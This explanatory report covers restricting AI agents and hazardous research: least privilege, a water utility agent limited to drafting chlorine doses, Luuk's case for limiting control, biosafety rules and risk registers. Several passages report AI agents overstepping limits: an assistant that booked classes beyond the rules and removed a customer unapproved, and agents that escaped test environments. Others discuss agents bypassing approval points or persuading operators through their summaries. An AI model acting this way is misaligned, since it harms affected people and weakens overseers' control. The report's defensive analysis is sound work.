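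Programs often show what they are allowed to do by sending a token, a piece of data that accompanies a request. A token can grant a narrow permission and expire after a set time. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a person can let a program read her calendar without giving it her password. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. Newer methods also require the program to prove that it is the token's rightful holder.

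Least privilege applies whichever method the utility chooses, but few organisations achieve it fully. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes broad permissions as an old problem that agents are likely to make worse.

### When the user is an agent

According to NIST, people commonly share their passwords with AI agents, so when an engineer's agent changes a setting, the records show that the engineer did it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system it works for. The agent could then receive only those of the engineer's permissions that its task requires.

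Giving an agent its own identity does not stop people from misusing its permissions, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file. An insider without special rights asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider could not have done directly. A system that checks only the agent's identity would allow this, so it also has to check the requester's rights.

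Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because a designer can list an ordinary program's operations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. An agent may also find actions that its user never considered. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had approved neither action. More careful instructions might have helped, but a booking system that blocked both changes would have been more reliable.

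The five-country guidance recommends several such limits. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged action, and the system should check permissions at each request instead of once at start-up. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Agents that read data should be separate from agents that act on it, and no agent should be able to change its own permissions. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, even with these controls in place.

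Common technical standards for this are still being developed. The paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February, proposed a NIST project to show how existing standards such as OAuth could work for agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, provides a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but the planned practice guide has not yet been published. The proposed examples are office work, security analysis and software development. None involves operational technology, and the project initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so a water utility would have to adapt whatever NIST produces.

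### A chlorine dose at a water utility

Suppose a water utility wants an AI agent to help set its chlorine dose. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the water, and too much is harmful. In this hypothetical plant, the normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre, and the control software accepts settings from 1 to 3. A physical interlock, a safety device that works regardless of the software's commands, stops the dosing pump if the dose exceeds 4.

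To keep an AI agent out of its control network, a plant can send a copy of its sensor readings to a database outside the network for the agent to read. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, favors pushing data out in this way so that an AI system does not become a permanent route into the control network.

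When the river warms, the agent drafts a change from 2.0 to 2.4 and attaches the readings that support it. It can write only to a queue of drafts. The operator on shift compares the draft with a reading from a second instrument. If she agrees, she enters the new setting under her own name. The log records the agent's proposal and her decision separately.

| Attempted act | What blocks it |
|---|---|
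| The agent sends a new dose directly to the pump controller | The agent's role does not allow it to change settings, and it has no network route to the controller |
| The agent gives itself the operator's role | Only a human administrator can change roles |
| The agent asks another agent with wider permissions to change the dose | The control system checks the rights of whoever made the original request |
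| A thief copies the agent's token and tries to change the dose | The token allows only reading data and submitting drafts, and soon expires |
| The agent drafts 2.9 when the water needs 2.0 | Only the operator's judgement |
| The agent drafts 30 instead of 3.0, and the operator approves it | The control software's range, then the interlock |
| The agent drafts 1.0 when the water needs 2.0, and the operator approves it | Nothing, though an alarm may detect the low chlorine afterwards |

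Access control is strongest against the first four acts. It does not check whether a permitted draft is good, so the fifth depends entirely on the operator. The interlock protects only against overdosing, and only if its designers chose the right quantity to limit. A limit on the pump's output caps the chlorine added per hour but does not cap the amount in each litre. If the water flow halves at night, the same output doubles the concentration, so the interlock has to take the flow into account.

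If a faulty sensor reads too low, a higher dose looks reasonable to both the agent and the operator, so the operator needs the second instrument. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

### What governments ask of operators

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the guidance together. The agencies ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. An operator that still wants AI should test it away from the live plant, keep an inventory of its AI components, and log their inputs and outputs. It should also make suppliers disclose any AI in their products, and seek the right to switch that AI off. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

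The guidance says that predictive models, such as one that detects early signs of a failing pump, typically work close to the machinery, while large language models typically belong in the business network, where they may use data exported from the plant. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce false but plausible answers. The agencies also tell operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

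The word "limit" is weaker than the Athens Roundtable's proposed red line, which would always require human intervention. CISA's guidance is also voluntary, whereas the EU's delayed high-risk rules will impose binding duties on some infrastructure systems. The operator decides whether to use AI, which actions count as critical, how many errors are acceptable and when the plant should stop relying on it. At the water utility, the operator formally makes the safety decision because she approves the dose, even if she approves every draft unchecked and is only what Khlaaf calls a "warm body".

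The utility's agent works in the business network but drafts settings for the plant, so the operator also has to combine advice from two documents. The five-country guidance on agents covers ordinary office and business computing, and refers readers to the December 2025 guidance for operational technology. In the December guidance, CISA and its partners acknowledge that current technical standards for AI are also mostly about ordinary computing.

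US agencies issued more guidance in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they urged developers to contain AI agents better after agents left test environments and entered other systems that year. The agencies also listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). Both documents are voluntary.

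A utility's approval procedures do not stop an attacker's agent. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against US governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The agents exploit the same weaknesses that attackers exploited before, but faster and in more places. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences: exposing fewer devices to the internet, installing security updates, requiring strong authentication and applying least privilege.

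Many water systems lack even these basics. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of them in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. Limiting what a utility's own AI agent can do is of little use if an outsider can reach the pump controller directly. The industry group calling for binding rules wants them only for equipment that federal agencies own, so they would not cover a town's waterworks.

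### Luuk's case for restricting control

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that this kind of restriction should come before attempts to limit how intelligent AI systems are. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents a system's impact on the world as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions that the system can carry out. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The term IKC stands for finding new ways to achieve something, KC for following known procedures, and C for the effect of authority alone. Luuk illustrates the last term with rulers of ordinary ability who caused enormous harm because they controlled a state.

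If all three quantities are 1, the total is 3. Without intelligence it falls to 2, without knowledge to 1, and without control to 0. The formula makes control the most important factor by construction, so it isn't evidence that control matters most. Luuk presents it as a way to distinguish the pathways, not as a measured law. It is still useful for the water utility, because an agent that can only submit drafts has little control however intelligent it is, although it has some because it can use a draft to persuade an operator.

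Luuk argues that intelligence cannot replace missing facts. Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked centuries of mathematics and measurements. In many physical fields, a very intelligent AI system would likewise have to wait for experiments. For a water utility, restricting knowledge means protecting details of the plant more than filtering textbooks on chlorine. CISA lists network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents among the data most valuable to attackers.

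Luuk tested his ideas in a simulation. An agent searches a list of possible discoveries, nine-tenths of which are certain to be useless in the four settings that compare digital and physical work. At each step it picks the best available option with probability β, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the options is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

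β + (1 − β)r

Dividing this chance for a capable agent by the chance for a weaker one gives the capable agent's advantage at that step. For β = 0.9 against β = 0.1, with 5% of options useful, the advantage is about 6.2. In this model, the advantage approaches 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 as useful options become rarer, but never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Luuk then added approval points to ten of the 100 potentially useful discoveries, choosing the ones that the most other discoveries depended on. An approval made a test take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. He ran each setting 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every discovery they could.

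| Setting | Time, capable agent (β = 0.9) | Time, ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Time, near-random agent (β = 0.0009) | Advantage over ordinary agent | Advantage over near-random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 10.5 | 90.3 | 814 | 8.6 times | 77.2 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 51.5 | 146 | 927 | 2.8 times | 18.0 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 979 | 8,753 | 80,626 | 8.9 times | 82.4 times |
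| Physical, with approvals | 1,846 | 10,093 | 79,062 | 5.5 times | 42.8 times |

The capable agent's advantage falls most against an agent that chooses almost entirely at random, from 77.2 to 18.0 times and from 82.4 to 42.8 times. Its advantage over an ordinary agent, which is the more informative comparison, falls from 8.6 to 2.8 times in the digital setting and from 8.9 to 5.5 times in the physical one.

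Much of this is because the capable agent took far less time to begin with. In the digital setting, it finished in 10.5 units of time without approvals, while the ordinary agent took 90.3. Approvals added 41 units for the capable agent and about 56 for the ordinary one, so they lengthened the capable agent's time by a much larger proportion. Even with approvals, the capable agent finished sooner than the ordinary agent did without them.

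In the simulation, limiting intelligence delayed the agent more than restricting control did. Requiring approvals lengthened the capable agent's digital search from 10.5 to 51.5 units, while replacing it with the ordinary agent lengthened the search to 90.3. The difference was even larger in the physical setting. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence causes substantial delays, but argues that restricting control is more practical. If AI improves very quickly, he argues, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, so the limits on control must already be in place. If it improves slowly, there is also time for those limits to work. He adds that less intelligent models are less useful, and that limiting one system does not stop another.

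This last point is the most convincing for infrastructure. A utility that chooses a weaker model for its own agent still can't control which model an attacker uses. A controller that accepts no commands from outside gives some protection against both models.

### Whether approval points hold

In Luuk's simulation, an approval point only delays a request. Operators never refuse one, which understates what a good operator can do to stop a dangerous dose. But agents also never bypass an approval point, and the favourable results depend on that.

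If the capable agent in the digital setting could bypass every approval point while the ordinary agent still had to wait, the capable agent would finish in about 10.5 units and the ordinary agent in 146. The capable agent would then be about 14 times as fast, compared with 8.6 times with no approval points. Weak barriers can therefore slow ordinary users without slowing the most capable agents.

Luuk argues that a superintelligent agent would not always get past a system's defenses. It would have to find a flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and each step depends on the particular system. This argument is fair for a well-designed plant, but much less reassuring for one whose controller is connected to the internet and still uses its default password.

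People can also weaken an approval point without any attack. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who receive too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit this by sending login requests until a tired user accepts one. An operator who receives ten drafts in an eight-hour shift has up to 48 minutes for each, but with 400 drafts she has just over a minute, even if she does no other work.

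The utility could require approval only for larger changes and let the agent adjust the dose freely between, say, 1.9 and 2.1. The operator would see fewer requests and could take each one more seriously, but the agent would actively control the dose within that range. This may be reasonable if mistakes are small and reversible, the range is narrow, and the interlock does not depend on the agent. It would go against the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, unless the utility could show that such adjustments qualify.

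An agent also writes the explanation that the operator reads, which gives it a chance to persuade her. Luuk proposes dividing authority so that an agent cannot gain control by misleading one person. Two approvers add little protection if both rely on the agent's summary, so at least one should check the original readings. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to remove approval steps because they slow down the work. A staff shortage could have the same effect at a small utility.

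Luuk concedes that his approach is weakest where everything is digital, because an agent that gains control of a payment system or a cloud service can act at once. He recommends hardware keys and other physical steps for critical actions. At a water plant, some limits can be physical, such as interlocks, which don't depend on an operator staying alert. But physical limits work best for quantities with a fixed safe limit, such as a dose or a pressure. Opening a circuit breaker on a power grid may protect one district or black out another, depending on the state of the grid, so no single fixed limit would make it safe.

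If the approval points fail, the operator has to be able to run the plant without the agent. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, argues that US policy on AI security should focus on keeping essential services running through an attack. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) highlights the report's survey, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. A utility that loses only its agent can usually fall back on conventional automation, so the figure matters most for attacks that disable that automation too. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need in such an emergency, so operators should practise running the plant without it.

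## How does science restrict its own hazardous research?

Biologists have relied for decades on physical limits like the water plant's interlock, and governments have since added expert review, funding rules and bans. These controls are much older than restrictions on AI models, so people have had more time to see how they fail.

### Biosafety levels

US laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, and many other countries use similar scales. Each level combines working practices, equipment and features of the building.

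| Level | Typical microbe | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | A safety cabinet for all open work, and air that flows into the laboratory from outside |
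| 4 | Ebola virus | A sealed suit with its own air supply, or a sealed cabinet, in an isolated part of the building |

Biosafety levels do not put any subject off limits. A scientist may study Ebola virus if she has a level 4 laboratory. The right level depends on the planned work as well as the microbe. The US manual that describes the levels is advisory. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, notes that the manual calls for a risk assessment of each protocol, because no single document can cover every combination of hazards.

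Anthropic loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its 2023 safety policy on biosafety levels. The analogy works fairly well for protecting a model's parameters from theft, but less well for the model's use, because a laboratory has to keep a virus inside, while a developer makes money by providing the model's answers to users. Biosafety levels also deal mainly with accidents, and do not stop a scientist from discovering how to make a virus spread faster and publishing the method.

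The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, attaches its own safety rules to its grants. Its current guidelines are almost 50 years old and cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which was new in the 1970s. They do not cover a dangerous virus that nobody has modified. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover any microbe that causes human disease, along with toxins and genetically modified cells. Rules that single out AI models by the amount of computing used in training could become outdated in the same way if developers find ways to reach the same abilities with less computing.

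The draft would also require institutions to report every incident at level 3 or 4, even if someone was only potentially exposed, according to a comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026). AI developers could use a similar rule for near misses, such as an agent that reached a restricted system but did no damage. NIH stopped taking comments in October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version appears.

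### Experiments of concern and the funding pause

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. The same change might work on a human virus such as smallpox, so the result alarmed people who worried about biological weapons.

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the US National Academies named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review before the work begins. They include experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, or help it spread or avoid detection. The committee did not ask for a ban on these experiments. It relied heavily on scientists to recognise their own experiments in the list and on universities' existing safety committees to examine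 them.

The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research listed seven similar effects but covered only work with 15 listed microbes and toxins. This made the policy easier to follow but left gaps. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is probably extinct in nature, from pieces of DNA they had ordered. A similar method might be used to make smallpox. The US policy did not apply, because horsepox was not among the 15 agents and a private company had paid for the work, which took place in Canada.

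In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government took the blunter step of pausing new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Within about two months, NIH had exempted some projects, including studies to develop mice that could catch MERS, which scientists needed to test treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review procedure replaced it.

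Anthropic's launch block on biology in Fable 5 was similarly broad, but the company narrowed it within about two months, compared with three years for the funding pause. A company can move faster because it needs nobody else's agreement, but Anthropic's early errors affected far more people than the few laboratories the pause stopped. Both broad definitions were most defensible as temporary measures while somebody worked on narrower ones.

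### US rules since May 2025

A stricter approach began in May 2025 with the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality" and suspended federally funded projects that might qualify as such research. It also displaced a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Research institutions had already drawn up plans to comply with that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

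The White House then missed its own deadline for a replacement. The American magazine Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely follow the 2012 policy:

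- making a microbe or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs, or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy no longer uses the list of 15 agents and is, in its own words, a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It covers any microbe that can cause harm, including those nobody has made yet.

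Scientists make the first judgement themselves. Before applying for federal money, the head of a project must state in writing whether the work meets the definition or might meet it. If it might, she and a committee at her institution analyse the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then sends a fuller assessment to a single national review board, which aims to finish its review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The board can recommend the work only if it is satisfied that the project will not meet the definition. If an experiment produces an unexpected, dangerous result, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

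The board may check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answered "no". A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. The penalty gives people a reason to answer carefully, but also to abandon borderline projects. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article in the Chinese science magazine 科技导报. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the magazine that the policy could be both too lax and too strict.

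The policy requires the board to be created by mid-October 2026 and the agencies to issue detailed guidance by mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspensions, which cover 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, continue until both the guidance and the review procedure are in place. A scientist whose project stopped in the summer of 2025 waited about a year to learn the rules for judging it.

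*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk banning research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Biosafety levels follow the same approach, which is a good way to reduce the danger of accidents but a weaker safeguard against someone misusing a published result.

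Research done entirely on computers remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. A federally funded scientist may therefore use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, but may not build it. The rule is sensible if laboratory work is the main obstacle to making such a virus, and it keeps a great deal of harmless modelling eligible for funding. But the scientist could share the finished design with someone whom the funding rules do not cover. Anthropic set its limit for Fable 5 earlier, at the design stage. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, which leaves room for a stricter rule later.

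The policy works mainly through federal funding, so it has little control over private companies that take none. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The same gap exists in the screening of DNA orders, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A similar condition on grants would do even less to control AI, since private companies develop the most capable models.

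### A tuberculosis experiment under two kinds of rule

Suppose a laboratory grows tuberculosis bacteria in rising doses of a new antibiotic to learn which mutations make them resistant. Doctors could then test a patient's bacteria for those mutations and choose a drug that still works.

Under the 2012 policy, this experiment needed no dual-use review because the tuberculosis bacterium was not one of the 15 agents. Anyone could have checked the list in a minute. The experiment produces the third outcome in the 2026 policy, resistance to a useful drug, so the decision under that policy depends on the possible consequences for society. One reviewer might approve it because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors have other drugs, while another might worry that a resistant strain could escape into a crowded city. The policy defines the "potential" for an outcome as a "non-trivial likelihood"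 as judged by relevant experts, but it does not say how likely that is in numbers.

The list gives consistent answers, but they can be wrong. It would also have allowed an experiment that made tuberculosis spread much faster. The outcome rule covers that experiment, but two universities may treat the harmless one differently, and neither can be sure how the national board will judge it. Tuberculosis projects made up a large share of the 2025 suspensions, which suggests that judging by outcome can stop a lot of fairly safe work.

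Lists have another weakness when AI produces the designs. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have often compared orders with known dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI could write a sequence that has the same harmful function but is too different to match. In one harmless case, a model designed working versions of an enzyme that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. The review recommends focusing on abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as transmissibility and immune evasion. This is close to the US outcome approach.

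What someone orders also reveals little about why they want it. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped to write the first US guidance on DNA orders, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group writing it asked what people were ordering and with what intent. The group built lists to address the first question, where it had more expertise, and did much less about the second. AI developers now face the same problem of judging intent.

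Rules based on expected outcomes work only if someone expects the outcome. The mousepox team did not expect its result, so an honest scientist filling in the new US form might well have answered "no". The duty to stop and report within 24 hours covers such surprises, but only once the dangerous organism exists. An AI developer likewise can't be sure before training which abilities a model will acquire, so it needs to test the model afterwards as well as make a forecast.

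Combining a list with an assessment of outcomes seems best for AI. A published list could quickly settle clear cases, such as requests to modify smallpox. For everything else, a reviewer or safety classifier would have to assess what the answer might enable. The United States still does something like this in biology, since the 2026 policy leaves in place a separate programme that regulates listed microbes and toxins. Assessing outcomes works only if people can get quick answers about borderline cases, which US scientists have not been able to do since 2025.

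### Who counts as a research subject?

Most universities already have a research ethics committee that reviews proposals before work starts. These committees developed out of medical research, and their main job is to protect the people taking part in a study, so they may not be the right place to decide whether an AI project is too dangerous.

*Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examined how research ethics committees handle AI. It found that the committees traditionally review only research on human subjects, and that many guidelines exempt work on publicly available data. Controversial studies that passed institutional review include some whose researchers claimed that image recognition systems could identify criminals or gay people from photographs.

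If researchers train such a system on photographs from public websites, they recruit no participants who could give consent or suffer side effects, so the committee may never see the project. The people most at risk are those whom an employer or a government later scans with the finished system. Most of them are not in the training data or otherwise connected with the study. An AI model trained to predict dangerous viral mutations raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it may involve no patients, yet the decision to allow it could affect anyone who might catch the virus.

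Committees also usually review a project only once, before it begins, but many of the harms become visible later. The institute also found that members are often unpaid and lack training in AI. When several universities or companies work on one project, their committees may apply different standards and delay the research. Company committees often keep their decisions secret, so outsiders can't tell whether these committees are more consistent.

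The institute drew on earlier studies, workshops with 42 people and eight interviews. These are good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but not of how often they occur. The institute's recommendations include reviewing risky projects at several stages, such as during data collection and before publication, and asking researchers to describe their work's wider effects on society. For a general-purpose model, the review before release probably matters most, because by then the developer can test what the model does.

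### China's two-stage review

China's ethics committees have a much wider remit. The country's general rules on science and technology ethics, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), took effect in December 2023. They cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that may endanger health, the environment or public order. A project on viral mutations could therefore need review even if it had no human participants.

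Universities, hospitals, companies and other organisations must set up a committee if they do sensitive work in fields such as medicine, the life sciences or AI. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the subject, in ethics and in law, and some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must vote in favour. The committee normally decides within 30 days and checks approved projects at least once a year.

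Some work needs a second review by experts whom the government selects. The 2023 list has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine: creating new species with a major impact on people or the environment, growing animals that contain human stem cells, altering human embryos or reproductive cells, and testing brain implants on patients. The other three mainly concern AI. In April 2026 ten government departments issued separate rules for AI research, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which repeat those three entries as a list of their own:

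- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The expert panel has at least five members, none of them from the committee that approved the project. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, normally within 30 days. After approval, the organisation has 30 days to enter the project in a national register, and the committee checks the project at least every six months. In an emergency, both reviews together should take no more than 72 hours, which suits an outbreak far better than the 30 days of the US fast track.

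This "list" describes effects and abilities more than named technologies, so applying it takes judgement. If the water utility's agent could change the chlorine dose by itself, its developer would probably need the second review. An agent that only drafts changes is harder to classify, because the rules do not define "highly autonomous". No AI entry mentions weapons, pathogens or hacking. A chatbot might qualify because it can influence public opinion, but not because it can explain how to enhance a virus. Almost none of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped in other countries cover those three fields either.

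The AI rules let a project skip the second review if it already falls under China's registration or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could exempt many of the most widely used systems from the expert panel.

It is too early to say how well the procedure works for AI. The industry ministry ran a trial in selected cities from June to the end of November 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews during the trial and use the results to update the list. Three reviews can reveal practical problems, but not how often a panel misses a dangerous project or whether two panels would reach the same decision.

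On the day the trial ended, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robots. According to 中国宁波网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, the guidelines focus particularly on robots that keep learning and adapting. Developers should define which decisions such a robot may make alone and which a person must confirm, and should keep its behaviour within what people can supervise as it learns. Periodic review is a weak safeguard against such changes. Even the six-month checks on listed projects may come too late for software, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months.

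## How does a risk register record and justify a restriction?

Organisations usually record the reasons for a restriction in a risk register, a maintained record of risks with their assessment, controls, owners and review dates. Without a written record of those reasons, a committee reviewing the restriction after six months can do little. For a closed field, a newcomer should be able to find in the register what harm the restriction is meant to prevent, what its drawbacks are and what evidence would justify ending it.

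### From a risk to a restriction

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026 mainly for government departments, is the current standard example. It includes a guide, a list of questions and a workbook for recording risks. Suppose the water utility uses it for the agent that drafts chlorine doses.

The team starts by identifying a risk, which the toolkit defines as a potential future event that affects the organisation's objectives. "The agent drafts too low a dose, and the operator approves it" is specific enough to assess, while "AI error" would be too vague. The toolkit's questions fall into nine categories, including security, fairness, and people and the environment. One question is whether the system could affect the safety of infrastructure.

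The team then describes how the harm could happen. A faulty sensor reads too high, the agent drafts a lower dose, the operator approves it without checking the second instrument, and people drink contaminated water. The team can consider a control at each step.

The team then scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A 10% chance scores 2 for likelihood. If the error would interrupt the water supply for more than a day, it scores 5 for impact, so the risk score is 10. Because AI projects rarely have much historical data, the UK government recommends combining the available data with model tests, expert judgement and trials.

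The toolkit lists four ways to treat a risk. The utility could keep the agent away from chlorine (avoidance), let it draft doses under conditions (limiting), make a supplier or insurer liable (transference), or do nothing more (acceptance). A domain restriction is a form of avoidance or limiting. Transference may pay for the damage, but it does not make the water safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes transference and acceptance from its definition of mitigation for this reason. The toolkit still suggests telling users that they rely on an AI system's output at their own risk. At the utility, this warning would make it easier to blame the operator for a bad dose but would not prevent one.

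The choice of treatment depends on risk appetite, which is how much risk the organisation will accept in return for benefits. The toolkit describes this as the hardest part to define, and its sample definitions illustrate the difficulty. For risks to people and infrastructure, an "averse" organisation has no appetite for projects with "a high chance" of repercussions. A "minimal" one, which is meant to be less strict, accepts only essential projects with a low chance of them. Read literally, the averse organisation could approve a low-risk, inessential project that the minimal one would refuse. Departments should replace the samples with their own wording, as they are expected to.

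Every entry also needs an owner, preferably one named person who can change the controls. If an entry lists "managers, staff and suppliers" as owners, effectively no one is responsible for it.

The team then assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place. If an alarm and a required check of the second instrument cut the chance of a bad dose from 10% to 2%, the score falls from 10 to 5. Someone with enough authority must accept this risk or pay for more controls. The team also sets a review date and lists events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a new model.

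### Catalogues of AI risks

A team that relies on its own imagination will overlook some risks, so it may want to start from a catalogue. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and also by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. A virus laboratory that had thought only about bioterrorism could look up unintentional harms that occur after release to find other risks.

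The source documents mention eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covers them all, so the combined catalogue is a better checklist than any single document. Unlike the catalogue, which collects risks that people have written about, a risk register lists the risks that one organisation has taken responsibility for. Slattery and colleagues could not have known how likely one laboratory's agent is to suggest a dangerous experiment, or who at that laboratory should prevent it.

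The number of entries on a subject is also a poor measure of its danger. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% of the catalogue, and unreliable AI systems make up 9%. These percentages depend on what people have written about and how finely they divided it.

### Why a bigger risk can get a smaller score

Scores make different risks easy to compare, but they can rank those risks wrongly. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), its public assessment of possible emergencies, uses lower likelihood bands than the AI toolkit and has bands for deaths. The likelihood bands were the same in 2026.

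| Score | Likelihood in the AI toolkit | Likelihood in the national register | Deaths in the national register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 5–20% | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 20–50% | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 50–80% | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

Now take two invented risks. A catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 100. An accident has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 10 people, so the expected number is 1. The UK government plots the two scores for each national risk on a grid and does not multiply them. If a team used the national bands but multiplied the scores, as in the AI toolkit, it would get:

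- catastrophe: 1 × 5 = 5
- accident: 4 × 2 = 8

A team that addressed risks in order of score, highest first, would deal with the accident before the catastrophe, even though the accident's expected death toll is one hundredth of the catastrophe's.

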